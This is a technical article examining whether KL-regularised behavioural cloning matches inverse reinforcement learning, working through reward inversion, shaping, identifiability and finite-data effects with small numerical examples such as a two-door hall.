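# Whether KL-regularised behavioural cloning implicitly shapes rewards the way inverse reinforcement learning does

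## What do cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and a KL penalty each do?

Imitation learning trains a system to act from recordings of an expert doing the task, such as a person driving laps of a track or a stronger program playing a game. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's choices by ordinary supervised learning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward, a numerical score for each choice, that would explain the expert's behaviour, usually while training a policy to collect that reward. Cloning needs only the recordings, whereas IRL usually has to run the learner in its environment many times, and its training can be unstable. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, argued that the two methods become similar when cloning includes a penalty for departing from a default behaviour.

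### States, policies and occupancy

A state s is the situation the learner faces, such as the view from a car's cameras. An action a is what the learner does in that state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward r(s, a) scores each step. The learner's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

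The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with the same discounting:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A car starts on the road, drifts onto the verge with probability 1% at each step, and never gets back. At γ = 0.99, its occupancy is 50.3 on the road and 49.7 on the verge. The total is 1/(1−γ) = 100 for any policy, so a driver who never drifts has 100 on the road and 0 on the verge. Some papers multiply occupancies by 1−γ so that they sum to 1. The expected return is the reward weighted by occupancy, E_π[r] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a). Dividing ρ_π(s, a) by the total for state s gives π(a|s), so the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy reaches. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this correspondence to treat imitation as occupancy matching.

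### Cloning and covariate shift

Cloning picks the policy q that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

maximise over q: E_D[log q(a|s)]

Here D is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs. A tabular policy has a separate entry for every state. If a state appears in D ten times, eight times with "left" and twice with "right", the best fit for that state is q(left) = 0.8. A neural network approximates this fit and also extrapolates to states that are not in D.

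This objective doesn't depend on where the clone's own actions lead. The clone learns from states the expert visited but has to act in the states it reaches itself. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples and makes further mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift. If the car has a 0.1% chance of drifting at each step, it spends on average 4.8 of its first 100 steps on the verge and 18.6 of its first 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off the road.

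*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the clone errs at rate ε on the states the expert visits, the clone's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess grows as T². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound and proposes a remedy, DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged data.

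The clone's shortfall need not grow quadratically with the horizon. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the maximum-likelihood objective above by bounding the mismatch between whole trajectories, whereas earlier work added up errors step by step. They assumed that the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and every time step uses the same parameters. Under these assumptions, the shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon when each step has its own reward, and does not grow when the total reward has a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with task length.

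Cloning can be much harder when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives problems in which a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert has an execution error exponentially larger, in the horizon, than its error on the expert's data, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies can avoid this, as can cloning from demonstrations that spread widely enough. The result also applies to IRL methods that never interact further with the environment, so having a reward is not enough to prevent drift. IRL's usual advantage comes from running the learner's policy in the environment, which penalised cloning alone does not do.

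### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

IRL uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward that would make them optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. For the careful driver, +1 per step on the road, +5 per step on the road and −1 per step on the verge all fit equally well.

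Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that neither rescaling a reward nor shaping it by adding a difference of state potentials changes which policy is best. Other differences between rewards do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. For example, a reward can fit flawless driving on the road and still make absurd behaviour optimal on the verge. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so unlimited data from one task would not resolve the ambiguity.

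A common way to find a reward and a policy together is the apprenticeship game:

min over π, max over r: E_D[r] − E_π[r]

The first term is the discounted reward that the demonstrator collects, estimated from the recordings, and the second is what the learner collects. One player picks a reward from a permitted set to make the gap between them as large as possible, and the other picks a policy to make it as small as possible. For the car that drifts at 1% per step, with rewards limited to the range 0 to 1, the reward player's best move is to assign 1 to the road and 0 to the verge, which gives a gap of 49.7. If the policy player responds by staying on the road, the two occupancies match and the gap is zero for every permitted reward.

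The second term is harder to compute because it depends on which states the learner itself visits. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) shows that cloning, too, can be written as a game between a learner and a discriminator. The cloning game uses only the expert's states, while the game that corresponds to IRL evaluates the learner's actions in the states the learner reaches. A penalty on cloning would somehow have to make up for that difference.

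*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) compares cloning with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's algorithm, in which a classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and its scores serve as the reward. The bound on lost return grows as 1/(1−γ)² for cloning and as 1/(1−γ) for GAIL, so at γ = 0.99 the factors are 10,000 and 100. Their ratio overstates the difference the theory establishes, because the two factors multiply different measures of training error, and GAIL's enters through a square root.

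### The KL penalty and the regularised game

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

Suppose q assigns probability 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right, while p assigns 0.5 to each. Then KL(q‖p) = 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193, using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite if q assigns positive probability to an action that has zero probability under p. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions here gives a different value, 0.223.

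Plain cloning fits the policy by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's action distribution to the clone's, averaged over the demonstrator's states. A KL penalty adds a second term that pulls the policy towards a prior policy p, which is chosen in advance and is often uniform over actions.

Adding such a penalty to the apprenticeship game gives the regularised IRL game, in the form that Watson and colleagues use:

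J(r, π, β) = E_D[r] − E_π[r − β log(π/p)]

The reward player still maximises J. The policy player minimises it, which now means maximising its reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the prior in every state it visits. Here β ≥ 0 is a temperature. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty and recovers the plain game, while a large β keeps the policy close to the prior.

A saddle point is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the smallest possible case, there is one state and one step, the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time, the prior is uniform and β = 1. At one saddle point, the learner also goes left 80% of the time, and the reward is 1.39 for left and 0 for right. J is then 0.193, the KL divergence computed above. If the policy player switches to always going left, the penalty grows by more than the reward does, and J rises to 0.416.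 Switching to an even split also raises J to 0.416. The reward player cannot gain either, because the learner and the demonstrator act alike, so every reward gives them equal scores.

The penalty also rules out an uninformative saddle point of the plain game, in which the reward is zero everywhere and the learner matches the demonstrator's policy. Under the penalty, a learner given zero reward returns to the 50/50 prior, so the reward player can do better by rewarding left. The reward is still not unique, since rewards of 6.39 for left and 5 for right would work just as well in this example.

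Ho and Ermon proved a general version of the matching result. With no restriction on the reward, the saddle-point policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. They also explain that exact matching is undesirable in practice, because a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs in a large environment and the learner would be forbidden from visiting them. Practical methods therefore restrict or penalise the reward.

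The game appears in several notations. Ho and Ermon use costs in place of rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) minimises over rewards and maximises over policies, with a bonus for entropy, the randomness in the choice of action. With finitely many actions, the KL divergence from a uniform prior equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy, so these versions of the game differ only in signs and a constant.

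### Three penalties that share a name

Watson and colleagues use KL terms in three places, and the argument is hard to follow unless they stay apart.

The penalty in their cloning step is a weight-space KL. Their policy is a network with a probability distribution over its weights w, and they maximise

E_D[log q(a|s)] − λ KL(q(w)‖p(w))

where p(w) is a prior over weights and λ sets the strength. This penalty is a single number for the whole network and involves no states at all.

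The penalty inside J is a policy-space KL. It compares action probabilities, π(a|s) against p(a|s), so computing it requires choosing the states at which to compare them. In the game, these are the states the learner visits.

A network can have a positive weight-space KL even when its policy-space KL is 0. Suppose the action depends on two weights only through their sum, and the prior gives each an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting the mean of one weight to +1 and the other to −1 raises the weight-space KL to 1, but the sum keeps the same distribution, so every action probability is unchanged and the policy-space KL is 0. When both policies come from distributions over the same network's weights, the policy-space KL cannot be positive if the weight-space KL is 0. The proof of the 2023 claim depends on this fact.

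The third KL term is used in the reinforcement learning that follows cloning. Watson and colleagues found that fine-tuning the clone with a uniform prior produced policies that diverged, so they penalised distance from the clone itself, which keeps the policy near behaviour already learned. If the clone goes left 80% of the time, a fine-tuned policy that goes left 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.037 from the clone and 0.368 from the uniform prior. This term appears in neither the cloning objective nor the theorem linking cloning to IRL.

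### The claim

In 2023 Watson, Huang and Heess proposed deriving a reward from the cloned policy as the log-ratio α log(q/p). They also stated a theorem that cloning with a KL penalty on the policy's weights gives, up to scaling and a constant, a lower bound on the regularised IRL game's objective, evaluated at that reward and policy. From this they concluded that regularising the clone "plays a similar role" to searching for the game's saddle point.

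## How can a reward be read off a cloned policy, and is it the demonstrator's?

A cloned policy gives the probability of each action but contains no reward, so inferring one requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turned rewards into actions. Watson and colleagues assume the demonstrator maximised its return minus a KL penalty for departing from the prior policy p. Under that assumption, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, and a short formula links the two.

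### From a reward to a policy

Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, the best return achievable from there after subtracting the KL penalty. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]

Here s' is the next state. In each state the policy q should maximise

Σₐ q(a|s) Q(s, a) − α KL(q‖p)

Without the penalty, the best choice would put all the probability on the action with the largest Q. To see what the penalty does, define a candidate policy q*(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for Q and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

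α log Z(s) − α KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q*. So the optimal policy is

q(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

and the soft value is V(s) = α log Z(s). As α shrinks, the policy concentrates on the best action. An action that has zero probability under the prior never gets any.

### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

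Q(s, a) = α log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s)

Since Q is also r plus the discounted value of the next state, subtracting γE[V(s')] from both sides leaves the reward:

r(s, a) = α log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

This is the inversion theorem of Watson and colleagues. The clone and the prior give the first term on the right, but the other two terms require the soft value, which nobody can compute without knowing the reward. They therefore keep only the first term, the log-ratio reward.

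For one state with two actions, a uniform prior and α = 1, a clone that goes left 90% of the time gives a log-ratio reward of log(0.9/0.5) = +0.588 for left and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for right. Multiplying the prior by the exponentiated rewards recovers the clone's probabilities, since 0.5 × exp(0.588) = 0.9 and 0.5 × exp(−1.609) = 0.1. These sum to 1, so Z = 1 and the soft value is 0. Only the gap of 2.197 between the two rewards affects behaviour.

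The reward is finite only if the clone gives both actions a nonzero probability. If the demonstrator goes left in all ten recordings, unpenalised cloning gives left a probability of 1, and the reward for right is minus infinity. A penalty that keeps the clone's probabilities away from zero prevents this.

By construction, the clone is optimal for this reward at temperature α. For each action it takes, a penalty of the same size cancels the reward α log(q/p), so its net return is zero. Any other policy π has a net return of −α KL(π‖q) in each state it visits. In the example, always going left gives a reward of 0.588 and a penalty of 0.693, for a net return of −0.105. Training on the log-ratio reward at the same temperature therefore returns the clone, which is why Watson and colleagues train with a lower temperature β. At β = 0.5, the odds of going left rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, a probability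 of 98.8%.

### Why dropping the soft value is harmless in the same environment

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a reward can change in a particular way without changing which policy is best. Choose any bounded function Ψ of the state, called a potential, and replace r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s)

In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Ψ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

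The original theorem concerned ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends only on action probabilities and the potential doesn't affect it. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) proved this for entropy-regularised learning, which is the case of a uniform prior. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) gives a short proof that the potential shifts all the Q values in a state equally, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it depends only on the differences between them.

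Rearranging the inversion theorem gives

α log(q/p) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

This has the form of r̃, with the soft value V as the potential. If the demonstrator was soft-optimal and the clone is accurate, the log-ratio is the demonstrator's reward after shaping. It also equals Q − V, the advantage of an action over the soft value of the state.

### Where the reward ends up

A small example shows how different a shaped reward can look from the original. A hall has two doors. The left leads to a room with a prize worth 2.44, and the right leads to an empty room. Opening a door earns nothing. A room's reward doesn't depend on the action taken there, and every action leads back to the hall. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and a uniform prior, the left door is worth 0.9 × 2.44 ≈ 2.2 more than the right, so the demonstrator chooses it 90% of the time. In the rooms, the demonstrator chooses evenly among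 the actions.

| Where | Demonstrator's reward | Log-ratio reward | Soft value of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, left door | 0 | +0.588 | 8.471 |
| Hall, right door | 0 | −1.609 | 8.471 |
| Prize room | 2.441 | 0 | 10.065 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 7.624 |

The demonstrator cares only about the prize, but the log-ratio assigns all the reward to opening the doors. The missing terms account for the difference. For the left door, 0.588 + 8.471 − 0.9 × 10.065 = 0, which is the true reward for opening it. But the demonstrations don't contain the soft values in the last column, which also depend on the dynamics. If the left door sometimes jammed, the hall's soft value would fall even though the prize stayed the same.

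Taking the log-ratio as the demonstrator's actual reward assumes that V is the same everywhere, so that the demonstrator doesn't care where its actions lead. Someone who likes the left door itself and someone who wants the prize behind it behave identically here.

### Other assumptions in the inversion

The temperature sets the scale of the reward. Assuming α = 2 instead of 1 doubles the rewards in the one-state example to +1.176 and −3.219, and the recordings fit both values equally well. The scale matters less when the log-ratio is only used to train a policy against the same prior, because the result depends only on the ratio of α to β. It matters more to anyone comparing the reward with other quantities, such as the penalty for a collision.

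The inferred reward also depends on the prior. Suppose the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time out of habit, so the true prior is (0.9, 0.1). The log-ratio of the policy to that prior is zero for both actions, but with a uniform prior the same behaviour looks like a preference for left.

The demonstrator must also be soft-optimal, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). A driver who always wants to go left but slips 10% of the time produces the same clone as the driver in the example. The log-ratio again gives a gap of 2.197 between the two actions, but this driver's true gap could be 100.

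Jacq and colleagues studied a demonstrator that breaks this last assumption because it is still learning. They observe two successive policies, π₁ and π₂, where π₂ is the soft improvement on π₁. They show that the reward, up to shaping, is

α log π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁(·|s')‖π₂(·|s'))]

Once learning stops, the two policies coincide and the KL term vanishes. This leaves α log π, which equals the log-ratio reward for a uniform prior up to a constant. While the demonstrator is still improving, the KL term acts like a bonus in states where its behaviour is changing. That bonus is not a shaping term, so a clone of a half-trained demonstrator can yield a reward with a different optimal policy.

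In a small grid world with known dynamics, Jacq and colleagues applied the formula to the exact probabilities of a uniformly random policy, which scored −19.7, and its first improvement, which scored 0.72. An observer trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible. They then estimated the policies from 1,000 state-action pairs per update and deliberately used the wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3. When the learner used soft improvements, as the formula assumes, the observer averaged 4.68 against the learner's 4.18. When the learner used Q-learning, which doesn't fit that assumption, the observer averaged 3.65 against the learner's 3.99, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

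### What would identify the reward

Even if all these assumptions hold, the potential remains unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised exactly how much freedom this leaves. They fix an entropy-regularised policy that gives every action positive probability. For any function v of the state, they show, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as its soft value:

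r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

Every choice of v gives a reward that fits the policy, and no other rewards fit. In ordinary reinforcement learning the set of fitting rewards is larger, because an optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined. In the doors example, the reward has six numbers, and the demonstrator's behaviour gives only three constraints on them, however many recordings there are.

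Changing the demonstrator's patience can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a second demonstrator has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward lies in the prize room, the left door is now worth only 1.22 more than the right, and this demonstrator chooses it 77% of the time. If the reward is for opening the left door, this demonstrator still chooses it 90% of the time. Swapping the doors also separates the explanations, because only a demonstrator who wants the prize switches to the right door.

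Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be identified up to a constant from the behaviour of two demonstrators who share it but have different discount factors or dynamics, provided that the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same shaped reward, because both demonstrators' behaviour would then fit the original and shaped rewards equally well.

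Cao and colleagues tested whether a reward can be recovered from policies on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions, using exact policies and dynamics. From six random starting points, they searched for a reward that reproduced one policy with discount factor γ = 0.95. The search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added a second policy with γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error.

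Checking whether two environments differ enough is difficult in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition with an equivalent test on a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. For n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The doors example needs a rank of 5 but reaches only 4, whether the second demonstrator has swapped doors or a different discount factor. Adding either second demonstrator is enough to locate the prize, but not to reveal a bonus that the demonstrator receives in the hall whichever door it opens.

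Such gaps are common outside toy problems. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators if part of the state evolves independently of both the actions and the rest of the state, as weather or customer demand often does. A driver might dislike rain, but because driving doesn't affect the rain, the dislike never shows in how they drive. This ambiguity may be harmless, and Rolland and colleagues give separate, weaker conditions under which the recovered reward still produces an optimal policy in a new environment.

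### When the dynamics change

The shaping theorem guarantees the same optimal policy only if the shaping term changes with the dynamics. The log-ratio reward contains fixed values of that term, computed under the original dynamics. If the dynamics change, those values no longer form a difference of potentials and can change the optimal policy.

The true reward and the log-ratio reward produce the same behaviour in the original building, but not after the doors are swapped. With the true reward, the best policy then goes right 90% of the time and finds the prize in 90% of rounds. The log-ratio reward still gives +0.588 to the left door and nothing to the prize room, so a policy trained on it still goes left 90% of the time and finds the prize in only 10% of rounds.

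Fu, Luo and Levine raised this problem in 2018 in their work on adversarial IRL. To address it, they look for a reward that depends only on the state and fit the shaping term separately, as do Jacq and colleagues. In the doors example this works with a single demonstrator. If opening a door carries no reward in itself, the preference for left must come from the rooms, and the prize room must be worth 2.197/0.9 = 2.44 more than the empty one. This result depends entirely on the assumption that doors carry no reward, and would be wrong for a demonstrator who likes the left door itself.

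Cao and colleagues found that Fu, Luo and Levine had not stated precisely what their condition requires of the available actions, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. For example, if only one action is available, watching the demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward, however richly the states connect. Cao and colleagues correct the condition and show that some policies fit no state-only reward.

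### Cloning first and fitting a reward afterwards

In December 2025, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how accurately a cloned policy can yield a reward from limited data. They avoid the missing potential by choosing one reward from the set that fits. Their method clones the demonstrator by penalised maximum likelihood to get a policy π̂, and then finds the potential f that makes the resulting reward as small as possible:

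minimise over f: E[(α log π̂(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')])²]

The outer average weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. The solution is unique because, when γ < 1, only the zero potential has a shaping term of zero.

The least-squares reward is unique but not necessarily the demonstrator's, and Belomestny and colleagues describe it as a canonical representative of the set. For a perfect clone in the doors example, least squares gives 0.12 to the left door, −1.09 to the right door, 0.11 to the prize room and −0.98 to the empty room. It splits the credit almost evenly between doors and rooms because several small rewards have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. With the doors swapped, a policy trained on this reward would go left 56% of the time, which is better than the 90% from the log-ratio but far from the correct 10%.

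The error bounds therefore limit the distance from the least-squares reward. They hold when there are finitely many actions, the discount factor and temperature are known, and the demonstrator's recorded trajectory settles quickly into its long-run behaviour. Every candidate policy must also give each action a minimum probability, which keeps the logarithms bounded. If there is no penalty and the candidates form a class of fixed complexity that contains the demonstrator's policy, the squared error in the reward falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps.

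Belomestny and colleagues also analyse neural-network policies, assuming only that Q varies smoothly with the state. If the state has d dimensions and Q has smoothness k (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the squared error falls as N^(−2k/(2k+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With k = 2, halving the squared error takes four times as much data in four dimensions and 64 times as much in 20.

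The paper proves a matching lower bound on the rate, which holds even for a method that already knows the potential. In this analysis, the difficulty therefore lies in cloning the policy, and the least-squares step does not amplify the cloning error. The penalty on the clone affects the bounds only through the accuracy of the policy. The least-squares step, not the penalty, chooses between rewards that fit the same behaviour.

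These rates assume that the dynamics and the demonstrator's long-run state frequencies are known. For the realistic case where they are not, Belomestny and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the dynamics with a limited set of basis functions and uses a second, independent recording of the same length. Its error bound includes a term proportional to 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. The bound shows that the method converges, but at common discount factors it is of little use for estimating how much data a user would need. The error measure also gives no weight to states the demonstrator never visits, where a learner may most need a reward.

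### The case for settling for a shaped reward

Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recover the true reward and call this "a reasonable compromise in practice". They want to correct the clone's covariate shift, which mainly requires a reward that draws the learner back towards the demonstrations. They also point out that demonstrations from two environments or with two discount factors are often unavailable, for example when teaching one robot one task. Anyone who needs the unshaped reward could train additional networks to separate out the potential, as Fu, Luo and Levine did.

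The shaping theorem supports this position as long as the robot stays in the demonstrator's environment. If the demonstrator was soft-optimal and the clone is accurate, training on the log-ratio at any temperature gives the same policy as training on the true reward at that temperature. In the original building, lowering the temperature to β = 0.5 raises the share of rounds in which the learner finds the prize from 90% to 98.8%, so it outperforms the demonstrator without access to the true reward.

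The same step can go wrong when the demonstrator's variation had a purpose. Suppose a driver turns right on 10% of trips because a sign that the cameras don't record closes the left road on those days. The clone learns the 90/10 split, and the log-ratio gives right turns a lower reward. Training at half the temperature then cuts right turns to 1.2%, so the car tries to enter the left road on most days when it is closed.

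## When is inverse reinforcement learning the same as plain cloning?

Training a policy on the log-ratio reward recovers the cloned policy if the temperature is the same one used to derive the reward. For the same reason, the regularised IRL game reduces to ordinary cloning when its two temperatures are equal.

### Equal temperatures

Let the reward player choose among log-ratio rewards r = α log(q/p), one for each policy q, and set the game's temperature β equal to α. The policy player's best reply to q's reward is then q itself, which earns a net return of zero. The soft value confirms this, because in every state

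V(s) = α log Σₐ p(a|s) · q(a|s)/p(a|s) = α log Σₐ q(a|s) = α log 1 = 0

The learner's term in J therefore vanishes, which leaves

α E_D[log(q/p)] = α E_D[log q] − α E_D[log p]

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the reward player's best move is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. This is plain cloning, except that the game's discounting weights step t of each demonstration by γᵗ. The strength of the KL penalty in Watson and colleagues' theorem is proportional to α − β, so the penalty is zero here.

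In the earlier one-state game, the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time. At α = β = 1, the objective is 0.167 for a clone that goes left 70% of the time, 0.193 at 80% and 0.148 at 90%. The objective is highest when the clone's policy matches the demonstrator's, and this maximum equals J at the saddle point.

The objective contains only states in the demonstrations. If the recordings never show a car on the verge, the choice of q there doesn't affect the score, and neither does the log-ratio reward. The original game also includes states the learner reaches, but at equal temperatures its reward and penalty cancel in all of them, so solving this version of the game does not correct covariate shift.

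### Why other rewards add nothing

The reward player might hope to do better with a reward that isn't a log-ratio. Take any reward r, with soft value V and soft-optimal policy q. The inversion formula gives

α log(q/p) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

Now average both sides over the demonstrations. The soft values cancel as they do in reward shaping, leaving only that of the starting state s₀:

α E_D[log(q/p)] = E_D[r] − E[V(s₀)]

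V(s₀) is the highest return the learner can achieve after subtracting the penalty, so the right-hand side is the game's objective for r when the policy player responds optimally. Therefore, r has the same objective value as the log-ratio reward of its own optimal policy.

This holds in the building with two doors. Starting from the hall, the demonstrator collects a discounted reward of 10.408 from the prize room. The hall's soft value is 8.471, which is 1.937 less. The log-ratio reward averages 0.368 per visit to the hall and zero in the rooms, so over 5.263 discounted visits to the hall it also totals 1.937.

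When the reward is unrestricted and the temperatures are equal, IRL finds the same policy as cloning, whatever the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this result and proves that r = log π, with a continuation value of zero, solves maximum-entropy IRL, the version with a uniform prior. The dynamics matter only when a user wants one particular reward. The user must then supply a normalisation, such as the reward for doing nothing in each state, and the method solves a linear equation to find the matching potential.

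In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), every solution to the IRL problem also minimises the cloning loss. But a minimiser of the cloning loss need not solve the IRL problem, because an IRL solution must also fit the dynamics. For imitation alone, cloning is easier because it needs no model of the dynamics.

### Finite data

The cancellation requires that the discounted visits to each state in the demonstrations equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the arrivals that the recorded actions would produce on average. This holds for the demonstrator's true occupancy measure, but in a finite sample the observed transitions can differ from that average by chance. Gleave and Toyer warn that the derivation fails for such a sample, although they consider it a reasonable approximation when the dataset is large.

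Suppose a corridor has one door, which opens onto a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each recording ends in the room reached. In ten recordings, the demonstrator reaches the red room seven times. The reward is +c in the red room and −c in the blue room. At γ = 0.9, the recordings have an average return of 0.9 × (0.7c − 0.3c) = 0.36c, while every policy has an expected return of zero. The reward player can therefore raise J without limit by increasing c, even though the demonstrator never made a choice.

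This luck makes no difference with a log-ratio reward, because the soft value is zero in every state and so the reward can't make one room better to be in than another. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for tasks of fixed length with bounded log-probabilities, the game over log-ratio rewards is equivalent to maximum-likelihood cloning, both on finite data and in the limit of infinite data. For other classes of reward, equivalence on finite data requires deterministic dynamics.

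They also identify the term left over at each step when the dynamics are random, which is the soft value of the state reached minus its expected value given the previous state and action. These terms average to zero over all possible recordings but not within one sample. With random dynamics, the choice of objective also affects computation. The game is convex in the reward, so any local optimum is global, but maximum likelihood over the same rewards is generally not convex.

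### Restricting the reward

Practical IRL methods usually limit which rewards are available. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with infinite data, solving the game over a class of rewards is the same as cloning over the policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in that class. Limiting the rewards therefore limits which policies the clone can learn. It also makes the result depend on the dynamics again, because they determine which policies are optimal for a given reward.

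Known dynamics and a restricted reward can give IRL information that cloning lacks. Suppose the building has a second hall with no recordings, where the right door leads to the prize room and the left door to the empty one. If the reward can depend only on the room, the prize room is again worth 2.44 more than the empty one, so IRL with known dynamics goes right 90% of the time in the second hall. A tabular clone has no data there, so every split between the doors fits the recordings equally well.

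Restricting the permitted rewards badly can make IRL worse than cloning. Suppose a driver can choose 30, 50 or 70 km/h and always chooses 50, while the permitted rewards are multiples of the speed. The best fit is a reward of zero. With a uniform prior, the learner then picks each speed a third of the time, which matches the driver's average speed even though the driver never chooses 30 or 70. Ho and Ermon raise the same objection to earlier apprenticeship methods, whose rewards were linear combinations of chosen features. IRL isn't guaranteed to imitate the demonstrator if no permitted reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour well.

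For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The excess is relative to the best reward in the class, so the result holds even if no reward in the class fits the demonstrator exactly. Foster, Block and Misra prove the same rate for cloning, using a different measure of distance and assuming that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Knowing the dynamics doesn't seem to improve the rate by itself. Any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning probably has to come from a reward class that describes the task more simply than a policy class does.

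### Penalising the reward

The other option is to allow every reward but charge for it. Let ψ(r) be a convex penalty, subtracted from the reward player's score. Ho and Ermon show that the resulting policy solves, in the notation used here,

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_D − ρ_π) + β E_π[log(π/p)]

where ρ_D is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, is the largest gap between demonstrator and learner that any reward can produce after paying the penalty. Charging for rewards thus amounts to choosing how to measure the distance between occupancy measures. With no charge, any mismatch makes ψ* infinite, which forces the exact matching that Ho and Ermon warn against on finite samples.

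If the reward player in the one-state game with β = 1 incurs a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared rewards, the best rewards shrink to about +0.2 for left and −0.2 for right. This pulls the policy towards the prior, so the learner goes left 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the demonstrator.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) learns a Q function and reads the reward off it as r = Q(s, a) − γV(s'). Its offline version replaces the starting value V(s₀) with the demonstration average of V(s) − γV(s'). Without a reward penalty, the objective is then

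E_D[Q(s, a) − γV(s')] − E_D[V(s) − γV(s')] = E_D[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

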